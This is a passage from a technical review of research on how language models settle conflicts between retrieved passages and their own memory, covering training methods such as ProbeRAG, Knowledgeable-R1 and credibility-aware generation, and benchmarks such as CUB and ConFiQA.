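A model that gives the false answer to 87% of MR questions can give the true answer to at most 13%, a smaller share than the untrained model got right. This comparison is rough because the papers use different prompts and test questions, but one paper counts giving the false answer as a success and the other counts it as a failure.

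### Two new mayors

In an invented example, a model remembers that Tom Orr is mayor of Alderby and Jane Pell is mayor of Carrow. Asked who holds each office now, it receives these passages:

- The council of Alderby elected Ruth Hale mayor in May. She succeeds Tom Orr.
- The council of Carrow elected Neil Voss mayor in May. He succeeds Jane Pell.

The first passage is true and the second is fabricated. Both are equally consistent with what the model has learned, and neither comes with a year, a source or another passage to check it against, so any rule that accepts Hale will also accept Voss. More training can't fix this, because neither the prompt nor the weights contain the information needed to tell them apart.

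Training can still set a general preference. Let *p* be the share of such passages that are true, and *f* the probability that the model gives the passage's answer instead of its remembered one. If the remembered answer is right whenever the passage is false, then:

accuracy = f · p + (1 − f) · (1 − p)

If *p* is the share of training passages that are true and *f* is the probability that the model follows a passage, then accuracy is linear in *f* for a fixed *p*. It is highest when the model follows every passage if *p* is above one half, and no passages if *p* is below one half. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers pushes the model towards one of these extremes. Ordinary fine-tuning instead minimises −p · log f − (1 − p) · log(1 − f), which is lowest at f = p, so the model learns to follow passages about as often as they were true in training.

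A learned preference for following passages, or for resisting them, can be wrong for the documents the model is given later. Suppose 80% of the training passages are true and the model learns to follow them all. If only 30% of the later passages are true, it will be right 30% of the time, whereas answering from memory would have been right 70% of the time.

The argument fails if some passages are more believable than others. A model can reject a claim that Carrow elected someone who died in 1850. It can also consider whether the fact is one that can change, such as who is mayor, or one that can't, such as a birthplace. A passage may also contradict itself, for instance by saying that Pell was still mayor in June.

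The model's confidence in its memory can also help determine whether it should follow a passage. If its memory of Pell is clear but its memory of Orr is faint, it can resist the passage about Carrow and follow the one about Alderby. This raises accuracy as long as clear memories are right more often than faint ones. But a clear memory can be out of date, and the model's memory is probably clearest for holders of famous offices, so it may resist the most important news.

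### Training to follow: ConFiQA and ProbeRAG

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* trains on counterfactual data: 13,500 ConFiQA examples, 4,500 from each of the three subsets. Training on questions the model can already answer would strengthen its reliance on memory. When the passage contradicts its memory, the model has to use the passage to produce the target.

The method, ProbeRAG, also tries to detect the conflicts. GPT-4o splits the passage into single statements, and the system keeps the ten most similar to the question. A small neural network called a probe takes the model's hidden state for each statement and predicts whether the statement conflicts with the model's memory. The system puts tags around the conflicting statements, and fine-tuning rewards attention to them:

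loss = (1 − λ) · L_answer + λ · average(1 − α)

Here L_answer is the standard loss, α is the attention weight from a later token to a tagged one, and λ is 0.1. Accuracy peaked with λ between 0.1 and 0.3, then fell at larger values even though attention to the tagged statements kept rising.

The probe was 87.5% accurate on ConFiQA for Llama-3.1-8B. But it detects whether a statement conflicts with the model's memory, not whether the statement is false, so it should tag both Hale and Voss, and the model would then attend more to both. Someone who wants a model to resist misinformation could use the same probe to reduce attention to the tagged statements.

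Most of the improvement on ConFiQA came from the counterfactual training and the selection of statements, not the probe. Without the probe, Llama scored 79.3% on MC, compared with 22.5% before training and 87.7% with the full method. But training to follow passages did not transfer well to FaithEval, where the conflict arises from a chain of reasoning. There, the version without the probe scored 47.6%, below the untrained model's 53.1%, while the full method scored 64.4%. These tests count the passage's answer as correct, so they would not penalise a model that follows every passage.

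### Training to resist: Knowledgeable-R1

Resisting a false passage is harder than following one because the model has to supply the true answer itself. Knowledgeable-R1, the method in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to resist false passages. For each question, the model writes 16 answers without the passage and 16 with it. An answer earns a reward if it matches the true answer.

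The training objective adds up three parts with equal weight:

J = J_PK + J_CK + J_RPK

- **J_PK** makes correct answers more likely when there is no passage.
- **J_CK** makes correct answers more likely when there is a passage, using the answers the model wrote with it.
- **J_RPK** takes the answers written without the passage, puts the passage back into the prompt, and makes the correct ones more likely there.

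The third part addresses a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning, which can only reward answers the model produces. A model that nearly always copies the passage will rarely give its remembered answer while the passage is in the prompt, so training has few chances to reward that answer.

Training raises or lowers an answer's probability according to its advantage, which compares its reward with those of a group of answers:

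A = (R − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

For J_PK, the group is the answers written without the passage, and for J_RPK it is all the answers. J_CK adds two advantages, one within the answers written with the passage and one within all the answers. The researchers intend the extra term to favour passages, which may be more up to date than the model's memory.

Suppose the model answers the Warsaw Pact question four times without the passage and four times with it, and the passage wrongly gives the answer as Russia. Without the passage, the model answers "Hungary", which is correct, three times and "Poland" once. With the passage, it answers "Hungary" once and "Russia" three times. Half of the eight answers are correct, so the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. In J_RPK, "Hungary" has an advantage of +1 and "Poland" has −1. In J_CK, "Russia" has an advantage of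 −1 relative to all eight answers and about −0.58 relative to the four written with the passage, for a total of about −1.58. The update makes "Hungary" more likely and "Russia" less likely when that passage is in the prompt.

If instead the model always answers "Poland" from memory and the passage correctly names Hungary, "Poland" gets −1 and "Hungary" gets +1, so training favours the passage.

A factor β, between 0.01 and 1, further favours memory during training by multiplying the negative advantages in J_RPK. On ConFiQA, β fell to 0.01 within eight training steps, which cut the penalty for a wrong answer from memory to a hundredth of its full size.

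### Results with correct and wrong passages

Half of the ConFiQA training passages were correct and half were wrong, with no label to show which. The table shows exact-match scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. GRPO is the standard reinforcement-learning method that Knowledgeable-R1 builds on, and here it uses only answers the model wrote when given a passage.

| Method | Correct: MR | Correct: MC | Correct: QA | Wrong: MR | Wrong: MC | Wrong: QA |
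|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no passage | 27.7 | 24.7 | 31.7 | 25.9 | 25.8 | 32.3 |
| Untrained, passage | 65.7 | 66.4 | 74.4 | 13.5 | 8.1 | 11.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.0 | 77.7 | 74.7 | 24.9 | 21.1 | 22.0 |
| GRPO | 77.6 | 77.4 | 80.0 | 26.9 | 19.7 | 26.0 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 75.1 | 75.5 | 80.9 | 43.9 | 37.3 | 29.4 |

When the passages were wrong, Knowledgeable-R1 beat GRPO by about 17 points on both multi-hop subsets but by only 3.4 on single-step questions. When the passages were correct, it scored about two points lower than GRPO on the multi-hop subsets and one point higher on single-step questions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the largest loss with correct passages was 4.3 points, on MR. The paper claims that accuracy does not suffer when the passage is correct. This is true compared with the untrained model, but not always compared with GRPO.

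The trained model still uses its passages. On the MR questions with correct passages, it scored 35.6% without the passage and 75.1% with it. (Two of the paper's supplementary tables appear to swap the MR and MC labels. The figures here follow the main results.)

Part of the gain with wrong passages comes from better recall or familiarity with the task, since training also raised accuracy without passages from 25.9% to 36.7% on those MR questions. The trained model scored higher still, 43.9%, when it saw the wrong passage, perhaps because an MR passage also contains true statements that helped it find the answer. The model trained with GRPO did worse with the passage (26.9%) than without it (31.5%).

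The best test of whether a model has learned to distrust passages in general is to give it correct passages for questions that the untrained model gets wrong from memory. A model that distrusts passages would do badly on these questions. Knowledgeable-R1 scored 69.1% on them in MC and 73.1% in QA, compared with 72.2% and 72.0% for GRPO. Where memory was right and the passage was wrong, it scored 79.6% and 66.0%, compared with 46.5% and 62.5%. In MC, it was therefore much better than GRPO at resisting false passages, but about three points worse at using correct passages when memory was wrong.

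The prompt doesn't label passages as true or false, so the model must be using some other cue. Its confidence is a likely one, because these two groups of questions differ in whether the model knew the answer. The model may also have learned to recognise how ConFiQA's false passages are written, since the training and test passages come from the same benchmark. Neither cue would help with the two mayors. None of the paper's test scenarios focuses on facts that the model once had right but that have recently changed.

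### How far the training mixture sets the preference

The researchers also varied the share of wrong passages in training. These are the MR scores for Knowledgeable-R1:

| Wrong passages in training | Correct passage in the test | Wrong passage in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72.1 | 17.3 |
| 25% | 73.8 | 29.3 |
| 50% | 75.1 | 43.9 |

When only 1% of training passages were wrong, Knowledgeable-R1 scored 17.3% on wrong passages and GRPO scored 14.3%. The paper takes this as evidence that the model learns a decision boundary and not just how often passages are wrong. But the model lost most of its resistance to wrong passages when they became rare in training, as one would expect from the mayor example.

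The middle column supports the paper's view better. If more wrong passages had made the model distrust all passages, its accuracy with correct ones should have fallen, but it rose slightly. The mixture seems to affect mainly how readily the model overrules a passage when it has a good answer of its own.

The trainer can also adjust this preference by changing the weights in the objective. Doubling the weight of J_CK raised accuracy on MC from 75.5% to 78.0% with correct passages and lowered it from 37.3% to 32.7% with wrong ones.

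### Questions that need both the premise and memory

Some questions require a model to override one remembered fact and use another. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, ask, for example, which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. The model has to accept the premise about Paris but still remember that the tower is in Paris. Unlike a retrieved passage, the question makes clear that its premise takes priority over what the model remembers.

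Yamin and colleagues tested this with yes-or-no questions about causes, such as whether heavy rain would help cacti grow if it caused deserts to expand. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 examples with written reasoning. When the premise added a new fact, the fine-tuned model was right about 90% of the time, compared with 60% to 75% for models without this training. When the premise contradicted what the model knew, accuracy was near the 50% expected from guessing before fine-tuning and only slightly higher afterward.

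When the premise was irrelevant to the question, fine-tuning improved GPT-4o but made Llama 3.1 8B less accurate, possibly because Llama is a much smaller model. Llama had apparently become more likely to use irrelevant premises.

To look for a cause, the researchers trained small models from scratch on an artificial network of facts, then fine-tuned them on two-step questions. A third of the premises changed the first step, a third changed the second, and a third were irrelevant. The models soon learned to repeat the name in the premise, which is always correct when the premise changes the second step. They never did well with irrelevant premises, even though they were trained on them. Models reached 100% accuracy on a control task with no conflicting facts, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the failure.

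In DisentQA, counterfactual examples had the opposite effect and helped the model recognise irrelevant passages. But those passages were on unrelated subjects, and the model could give its remembered answer separately from the one based on the passage. In the artificial network, the model had to work out whether the premise affected either step before giving a single answer.

The timing of the counterfactual examples also mattered. When Yamin and colleagues mixed them into the original training, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest of the three types. A special token marking these examples made the models learn faster.

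### Adding the missing cue

It is easy to choose between the two mayors if the prompt shows that one passage comes from a newspaper and the other from an unreliable website. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) trains models to use this kind of information. Its method, credibility-aware generation (CAG), labels each passage as having high, medium or low credibility.

To create training data, Pan and colleagues used a retriever to score documents and sentences for relevance, then divided the scores into the three levels. They gave GPT-3.5 the question, the labelled text and the correct answer, and had it write an explanation that took the labels into account. They then fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral models to produce these explanations. They report about 15,000 examples, although their counts by dataset add up to 27,440.

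The training labels reflect only relevance, but the test labels also include age and source:

credibility = min( max(R − ⌊T / threshold⌋, 1), S )

R is the passage's relevance and S is the reliability of its source, both from 1 (low) to 3 (high). T is the passage's age when the user asks the question, and the brackets round down. A fresh, relevant newspaper report on Alderby scores 3. The invented report on Carrow scores 1 if its source is unreliable, however relevant it is. With a threshold of one month, a relevant newspaper report that is two months old also scores 1, so a low label can mean that a passage is false, old or off topic.

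The table shows results for Llama-2-7B. A response counts as correct if it contains the reference answer. In EvolvingTempQA, 80% of the documents are outdated or irrelevant. In NewsPollutedQA, a set of four-option news questions, 75% of the articles are fakes written by language models to support a wrong option.

| Test | Untrained, no labels | Untrained, labels | Fine-tuned and tested without labels | CAG |
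|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 28.0 | 37.6 | 32.4 | 50.9 |
| 2WikiMHQA | 31.2 | 17.6 | 24.5 | 57.8 |
| EvolvingTempQA | 43.3 | 48.6 | 59.2 | 82.6 |
| NewsPollutedQA | 17.9 | 21.3 | 32.9 | 44.2 |

Putting labels in the prompt of an untrained model helped on three tests and hurt on one. CAG did much better on all four, even though its training labels carried no information about dates or sources. It had learned to use the labels regardless of why they were assigned. As the share of fake passages rose from 50% to 75%, the CAG version of Mistral-7B's score fell from 67.9% to 61.3%, while untrained Mistral with the same labels fell from 51.5% to 31.5%.

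Pan and colleagues produced the fake news themselves and gave every item a low source rating, so the test measures whether the model makes good use of a reliable warning, not whether it can detect fake news.

The fine-tuned control lacked the explanations as well as the labels, so the comparison does not isolate the labels' effect. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the labels and told it to reason about them, it scored 45.0% on NewsPollutedQA and 80.6% on EvolvingTempQA without fine-tuning. These scores are close to CAG's with the smaller Llama model.

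### When the labels are wrong

Pan and colleagues compared the retriever's relevance labels with perfect ones, which marked the supporting passages as high and all others as low. With perfect labels, the 7-billion-parameter CAG model's score rose from 34.0% to 62.6% on MuSiQue and from 56.2% to 69.8% on 2WikiMHQA, but only from 49.6% to 50.5% on ASQA. Errors in the labels can therefore lower scores substantially, although perfect labels also identify the passages that contain the answer, which no real retriever can do reliably.

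Labelling a fake article as highly credible would probably do more harm than those errors about relevance, because a model trained to rely on passages with high labels would be less likely to use its memory or a better passage with a lower label.

Deleting every passage with a low label can lead to less accurate answers than showing the model all the passages with their labels. On NewsPollutedQA, ChatGPT scored 29.1% after deletion and 40.8% with all the labeled passages. Deletion should have removed every fake, since they all had low labels. It probably removed genuine articles too, because the formula also gives a low label to an article when the retriever underestimates its relevance.

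Several later systems estimate credibility without training the answering model to use labels. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rates a document as more credible if it agrees with the others. It then uses this estimate when the model answers, in some cases by changing the model's attention directly. This needs no manual labels and should work well against a single false passage. But several copies of the same falsehood would raise one another's ratings, and the first true report of Hale's election could be rated less credible than older articles naming Orr.

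Other systems rate the source. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that scores each source, adjusts the score with user feedback, and uses it when ranking the source's documents. Because models sometimes answer without using the retrieved documents, the system checks whether an answer is grounded in them before crediting a source.

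*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's similarity score by a fixed reliability value for its type of source. To use invented numbers, a forged post with a similarity of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.3 would score 0.27, and a newspaper report with a similarity of 0.7 and a reliability of 0.9 would score 0.63. The evaluation covers only cases where the metadata identify the low-credibility documents. If the newspaper wrongly reported that Voss had won, its article would still rank first.

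## Tests of whether trained models neglect good passages

Training a model to resist bad passages is of little use if the model also stops using good ones. RetRobust seemed to avoid this problem, since its training mixture left scores with top-ranked passages almost unchanged. But most research teams have tested their methods on data they chose themselves. Hagström and colleagues built CUB to compare techniques under the same conditions. They tested seven techniques on 11 models, though not every technique on every model. The only fine-tuning technique they tested follows KAFT.

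### How CUB measures neglect

CUB gives the model one gold, conflicting or irrelevant passage at a time. A conflicting passage supports a different answer from the one in the model's memory. The questions come from three datasets.

In CounterFact, which is synthetic, the model completes a sentence such as "The White Stripes originated in" after reading a one-sentence passage that gives the true answer (Detroit), a false one (Bristol) or an unrelated fact. In the Natural Questions data, the conflicting passages contain a false answer in place of the true one, and the irrelevant passages are distractors. DRUID contains real claims from fact-checking sites, with evidence from the web. The model answers "True", "False", or "None" if the evidence is insufficient.

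On CUB, a model earns a point for giving the answer that a gold or conflicting passage supports, or for keeping its closed-book answer when the passage is irrelevant. CUB compares only the first token of each answer. For a fine-tuned model, the closed-book answer is the one it gives after fine-tuning.

A model that ignored every passage would score 100 on irrelevant passages and close to zero on conflicting ones. The gold condition reveals neglect only on questions the model can't answer from memory. CounterFact has few of these, since every model could complete at least 70% of the sentences correctly without help.

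### What KAFT-style training changed

Hagström and colleagues first asked each model the training questions without passages. They then paired irrelevant passages only with questions the model had answered correctly, so the closed-book answer and the reference answer were the same. This avoids the unsupported targets that made models less likely to follow relevant passages in KAFT's ablation. By sampling weight, about 63% of the examples had relevant passages, 22% irrelevant ones, 9% none and 6% counterfactual ones.

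They fine-tuned eight models, but not the three they could reach only through an API. The table shows the average score change in points across the eight, calculated from the published results.

| Dataset | Gold | Conflicting | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | +0.5 | +21.9 | +1.2 |
| Natural Questions | −1.4 | +1.6 | +5.9 |
| DRUID | +1.3 | −18.7 | −0.7 |

The scores in the irrelevant column for DRUID are unreliable because the test set has only 17 such items. On Natural Questions, the averages don't show that results differ between base models and instruct models, which have had further training to follow instructions. Each cell gives the score before and after fine-tuning.

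| Model | Gold | Conflicting | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 43.0 → 46.9 | 37.6 → 42.3 | 13.7 → 13.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 52.7 → 54.0 | 43.9 → 49.6 | 16.2 → 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44.0 → 66.1 | 41.1 → 61.9 | 22.4 → 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7 → 76.7 | 65.6 → 68.8 | 25.3 → 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 77.3 → 79.2 | 66.7 → 69.2 | 39.7 → 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 70.1 → 51.0 | 62.8 → 45.6 | 28.2 → 42.2 |
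| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 76.2 → 59.6 | 65.0 → 52.7 | 31.0 → 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 81.4 → 71.6 | 59.9 → 64.9 | 43.8 → 42.0 |

All five base models got better at using gold and conflicting passages. Qwen 7B and 32B also improved substantially on irrelevant passages, as they should if they use passages selectively. Fine-tuned Qwen 7B roughly matched Qwen 32B without fine-tuning in all three conditions, and fine-tuned Qwen 32B used relevant passages better than any other combination of model and technique on this dataset.

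The two smaller instruct models gained 14 and 17 points on irrelevant passages but lost 19 and 17 on gold ones. They seem to disregard context in general, but the accuracy figures suggest that something else also went wrong. For Qwen 7B Instruct, accuracy with irrelevant passages fell from 47.1% to 35.3%, even though the model kept its closed-book answer more often. The advantage of a gold passage over an irrelevant one shrank only from 29 points to 24, so much of the loss was not specific to good passages.

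Answer format is one possible cause. Only the first token of an answer is scored, so a model that starts its answers differently after fine-tuning can appear to neglect a passage it has read correctly. Some of the passages labeled irrelevant may also be gold. For 14% of them, at least five of nine models switched to the correct answer after reading the passage. A model that ignores such a passage loses accuracy but is still scored as robust.

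The trade-off also appears without fine-tuning. In another of the seven techniques, the model first classifies the passage as relevant or irrelevant, and answers without it if it is irrelevant. On Natural Questions, this raised Qwen 7B Instruct's score with irrelevant passages from 31.0 to 73.3 but lowered its score with gold passages from 76.2 to 66.1. The model classified 19% of the gold passages as irrelevant.

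### Answering "False" to every claim

The largest losses were on DRUID, where Qwen 7B Instruct's score with conflicting evidence fell from 57.1 to 13.2 and Qwen 1.5B Instruct's fell from 70.3 to 14.5.

CUB and KAFT have different rules for insufficient evidence, which partly explains the result. Hagström and colleagues count evidence as conflicting if it does not support the fact-checkers' verdict. In 84% of these cases the evidence is insufficient, and the correct answer in CUB is then "None". KAFT trains a model to answer from memory when a passage does not settle the question, so a model that has learned this rule would get these cases wrong without neglecting useful evidence.

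Pythia's results are stronger evidence of neglect. After fine-tuning, it scored 81.5 with gold evidence and 1.4 with conflicting evidence. In the full dataset, 81.5% of the claims with gold evidence are false, and 1.4% of the conflicting evidence points to "False", so a model that answered "False" to every claim would get almost exactly these scores. Before fine-tuning, Pythia scored 84.1 and 9.4, so it was making at least some use of the evidence.

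Fine-tuned Qwen 7B behaved almost the same way, with scores of 86.4 and 1.8, despite its good results on Natural Questions. Its accuracy on claims with conflicting evidence still rose from 57.6% to 74.8%, because about three quarters of those claims are false, so a test that counted only correct verdicts would have shown a large improvement.

Some models kept using the evidence. With gold evidence, Qwen 7B Instruct improved from 87.8 to 96.4, and Qwen 32B stayed at about 98. The same training recipe can therefore have opposite effects on different models and tasks, so a result from one model and one dataset is weak evidence for a general claim.

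### Large gains on synthetic conflicts

On CounterFact, fine-tuning raised the average score with conflicting passages by 22 points, compared with less than two on Natural Questions. Hagström and colleagues report that prompting, fine-tuning and one method of switching off attention heads all brought the CounterFact score close to 100. Their table supports this for prompting, which gave at least 94 on all eight models, but scores after fine-tuning ranged from 18.0 on Qwen 32B Instruct to 93.2 on Qwen 1.5B Instruct.

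Prompting worked so well because the default CounterFact prompt contained no instructions or examples. A bare sentence about Bristol gives a model little indication that it should repeat it. Much of the apparent neglect of context before fine-tuning was therefore due to the prompt, and a few lines of instruction fixed it more reliably than fine-tuning did.

CUB also has a finer score, based on the probability of the relevant token before (p₀) and after (p₁) the model sees the passage:

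(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) if the probability rises

(p₁ − p₀) / p₀ if it falls

Fine-tuned instruct models scored especially low on this measure. Hagström and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had already raised the probability these models give to the passage's answer when no passage is provided. If a passage raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9, the score is 0.88, but if the probability starts at 0.7, the same final probability gives only 0.67. A lower score can therefore reflect stronger memory rather than less use of the passage, though stronger memory may itself lead a model to use the passage less.

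### When memory already supplies the answer

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tested models throughout instruction tuning to see whether they followed a supplied text that contradicted their memory. The models' reliance on the text rose at first, then fell as training continued, even as their scores on standard benchmarks kept improving.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* traces the fall to training examples whose answers are already in the model's memory, because updates from these examples mainly strengthen what is stored there.

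A simplified calculation, made up for illustration, shows how this could work. Suppose the model takes its answer from the passage with probability α and from memory otherwise. Reading gives the target with probability r, and memory gives it with probability m. Then:

P(target) = αr + (1 − α)m

loss = −log P(target)

slope of the loss with respect to α = −(r − m) / P(target)

Training moves α in the direction that lowers the loss. It therefore raises α when reading is more likely than memory to produce the target, and lowers it when memory is more likely. With α at 0.5, four kinds of example give these slopes:

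| Training example | r | m | P(target) | Slope | Effect on reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold passage, unknown answer | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.475 | −1.8 | Strong push up |
| Gold passage, known answer | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.925 | +0.05 | Slight push down |
| Irrelevant passage, known answer | 0 | 0.95 | 0.475 | +2.0 | Strong push down |
| Counterfactual passage, target follows it | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | −2.0 | Strong push up |

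A gold passage with a known answer hardly affects reading, but a dataset may contain a great many such examples. Their relative influence also grows as training continues, because the push towards reading from an unknown answer falls from about 17 when the model never reads to 0.9 when it always does, while the opposite push from known answers stays near 0.05.

That would slow the rise in reading, but reading would fall only if something else also changed. For example, the model may gradually memorise answers it first had to read, which turns examples of the first kind into examples of the second. The calculation also treats reading and memory as separate routes, whereas a real network mixes them.

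### The same argument applied to irrelevant passages

Goyal and colleagues studied general instruction tuning, so applying their argument to noisy-passage training is an inference. In the simplified calculation, the push against reading is about 37 times as strong from an irrelevant passage with a known answer as from a gold passage with a known answer. Yoran and colleagues tried to select irrelevant passages with known answers for RetRobust, and CUB's version of KAFT uses known answers for all its irrelevant passages. Keeping only known answers removes unsupported targets but does not weaken this push.

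How much harm noisy training does depends on whether the model can tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones. If it can, it may in effect have a separate α for each kind, and noisy training lowers only the α for irrelevant passages. Otherwise, both fall. Training on random passages should therefore do little damage to the model's use of good ones. Training on distractors should do more, at least until the model learns to tell them from relevant passages.

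Earlier experiments give mixed evidence. Ding and colleagues' models lost little performance when trained only on irrelevant passages, but the models that Uzunoglu and colleagues trained on off-field documents benefited less from helpful ones. Neither experiment measured the two tendencies separately, so the inference remains untested.

The last row of the table shows why counterfactual data is appealing. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* cites 2024 work in which such data made models rely less on memory and more on context. But the shift towards context affects good and bad passages alike, as does the shift away from it, so the model may also follow false passages more often.

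### Neglect that depends on the prompt's format

A model may neglect its context even when it is able to use it. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* compared the base and instruct versions of eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, running 400 tests on each. Each test hid a sentence in a long stretch of irrelevant text and asked the model for the information in that sentence. Most of the models made more errors after instruction tuning.

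The errors depended heavily on the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. When the researchers removed these markers, the instruct models recovered, and some did better than their base versions. Llama-2-13B-Chat recalled 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it. The models could still search the text after instruction tuning, but the tuning made them less likely to do so in a conversation.

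The template also shifted attention from the user's text to the model's own. Manually raising the attention on the user's text brought Llama-2-13B-Chat's recall up to 93.8%, less than halfway back to its score without the template. It also lowered the model's score on DROP, a set of reading questions that require arithmetic, from 46.2 to 45.8. The shift in attention therefore explains at most part of the problem.

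The researchers' remedy is to mark the training examples that depend on the user's text. They score each response y by how much attention its tokens pay to that text:

s(y) = average over the tokens of y of [ maxₕ Σₓ Attₕ(token, x) ]

Here x runs over the user's tokens, h over the attention heads in one middle layer, and Att is the attention weight. If the score exceeds a threshold, the program adds a special token to the user's instruction. After training, adding this token to a prompt makes the model attend more to the user's text. Models trained this way did better than ordinarily fine-tuned ones on tasks that require the context and performed similarly on general tasks.

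The study's test resembles a search for one good passage among bad ones, but the study used general instruction data and did not test noisy-passage training. It suggests that a loss on gold passages after noisy training could also be tied to a particular prompt format, just as Bhushan and colleagues found that a loss could be confined to certain chapters of a book. Testing a trained model with several prompt formats would show whether it is. The special token is less useful for retrieval because whoever adds it must already know that the passages deserve attention.

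Instruction tuning can also make a model more likely to reject some texts without making it disregard them all. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares base and instruct models from three families. The instruct models were much more likely to reject a false fact stated briefly without support, but they still accepted one when it came in a coherent passage. Similarly, among the Qwen models in CUB, instruction tuning correlated with lower scores on CounterFact's one-sentence conflicts (rank correlation −0.36) but not on the longer conflicting passages of Natural Questions (+0.05). A test that uses bare one-line contradictions can therefore overstate how much a model neglects real retrieved text.

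### Training with and without context

How much a model relies on context also depends on whether its training prompts include any. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, trained two versions of each of three models on the same 29,000 instructions and responses, one with relevant passages and one without. When both versions were given passages in the test, the one trained with passages scored higher on average over 11 datasets, by 6.3 points for Llama 2 7B, 3.8 for Llama 3.1 8B and 6.3 for Qwen2.5 7B. The gain was larger on a set of counterfactual passages, where Llama 2's score rose from 54.1% to 75.1%. A few scores fell, including Llama 2's on T-REx, from 69.8% to 60.2%.

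The researchers also measured the models' attention while they answered Natural Questions. The version trained with passages gave most attention to the passage for 60.6% of the tokens it wrote, compared with 23.6% for the version trained without them. The researchers then compared each model's hidden states with and without a passage, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The average was 0.55 for the version trained with passages and 0.83 for the one trained without them, so adding a passage changed the hidden states much more in the version trained with passages.

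This comparison could also help study noisy-passage training. If a model uses context selectively, its hidden states should be similar with an irrelevant passage and with no passage, at least by the time it answers, but should differ when a gold passage supplies a missing fact. A model that ignores context in general should have similar states in all three cases.

When tested without passages, the model trained with them did worse than the model trained without them. It relied more on passages and less on memory, which is the opposite of neglecting passages in general. It had also memorised less of what it was taught. After training on counterfactual data, it had learned fewer of the false answers and kept more of its original knowledge than the model trained without passages.

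*Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), an earlier version of this study, also compares three kinds of training passage. The average score over the 11 datasets was 59.2 after training on passages that agreed with the model's memory, 53.6 after training on counterfactual passages, and 49.1 after training on invented facts that the model could not have known. If models neglected their passages mainly because they already knew the answers, the order should have been the reverse.

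One possible explanation is that most of the test questions have true answers, so a model trained on false ones may forget useful facts. The invented facts may also resemble the test data less than the original passages do. The two studies also make different comparisons, since Goyal and colleagues compare a model with itself earlier in training, while this study compares models trained on different data. A model's reliance on context could rise and then fall during training, yet still end higher than that of a model trained without passages. Even so, the result is a reason to be wary of filling a training set with counterfactual passages to prevent neglect.

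Training normally computed the loss only on the response tokens. Including the passage tokens too made the model recall more when it had no passages but use passages less when they were available, probably because it had been trained to memorize them.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues then looked for a way to keep both abilities. Among models trained on the same number of examples, the one trained with passages in half of them had the best balance. Using two models did slightly better, scoring 56.7 on average compared with 55.6 for the best single model. A router sent each question to the model trained with passages if the prompt contained any, and otherwise to the model trained without them.

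All the passages in these experiments were supposed to be relevant and reliable, so the study did not test noisy-passage training. The router would not help a RAG system whose search has failed, because the prompt would still contain passages and the router would pick the model that relies on them most. To help, it would have to judge whether the passages are good, which is the same problem noisy-passage training is meant to solve within a single model.
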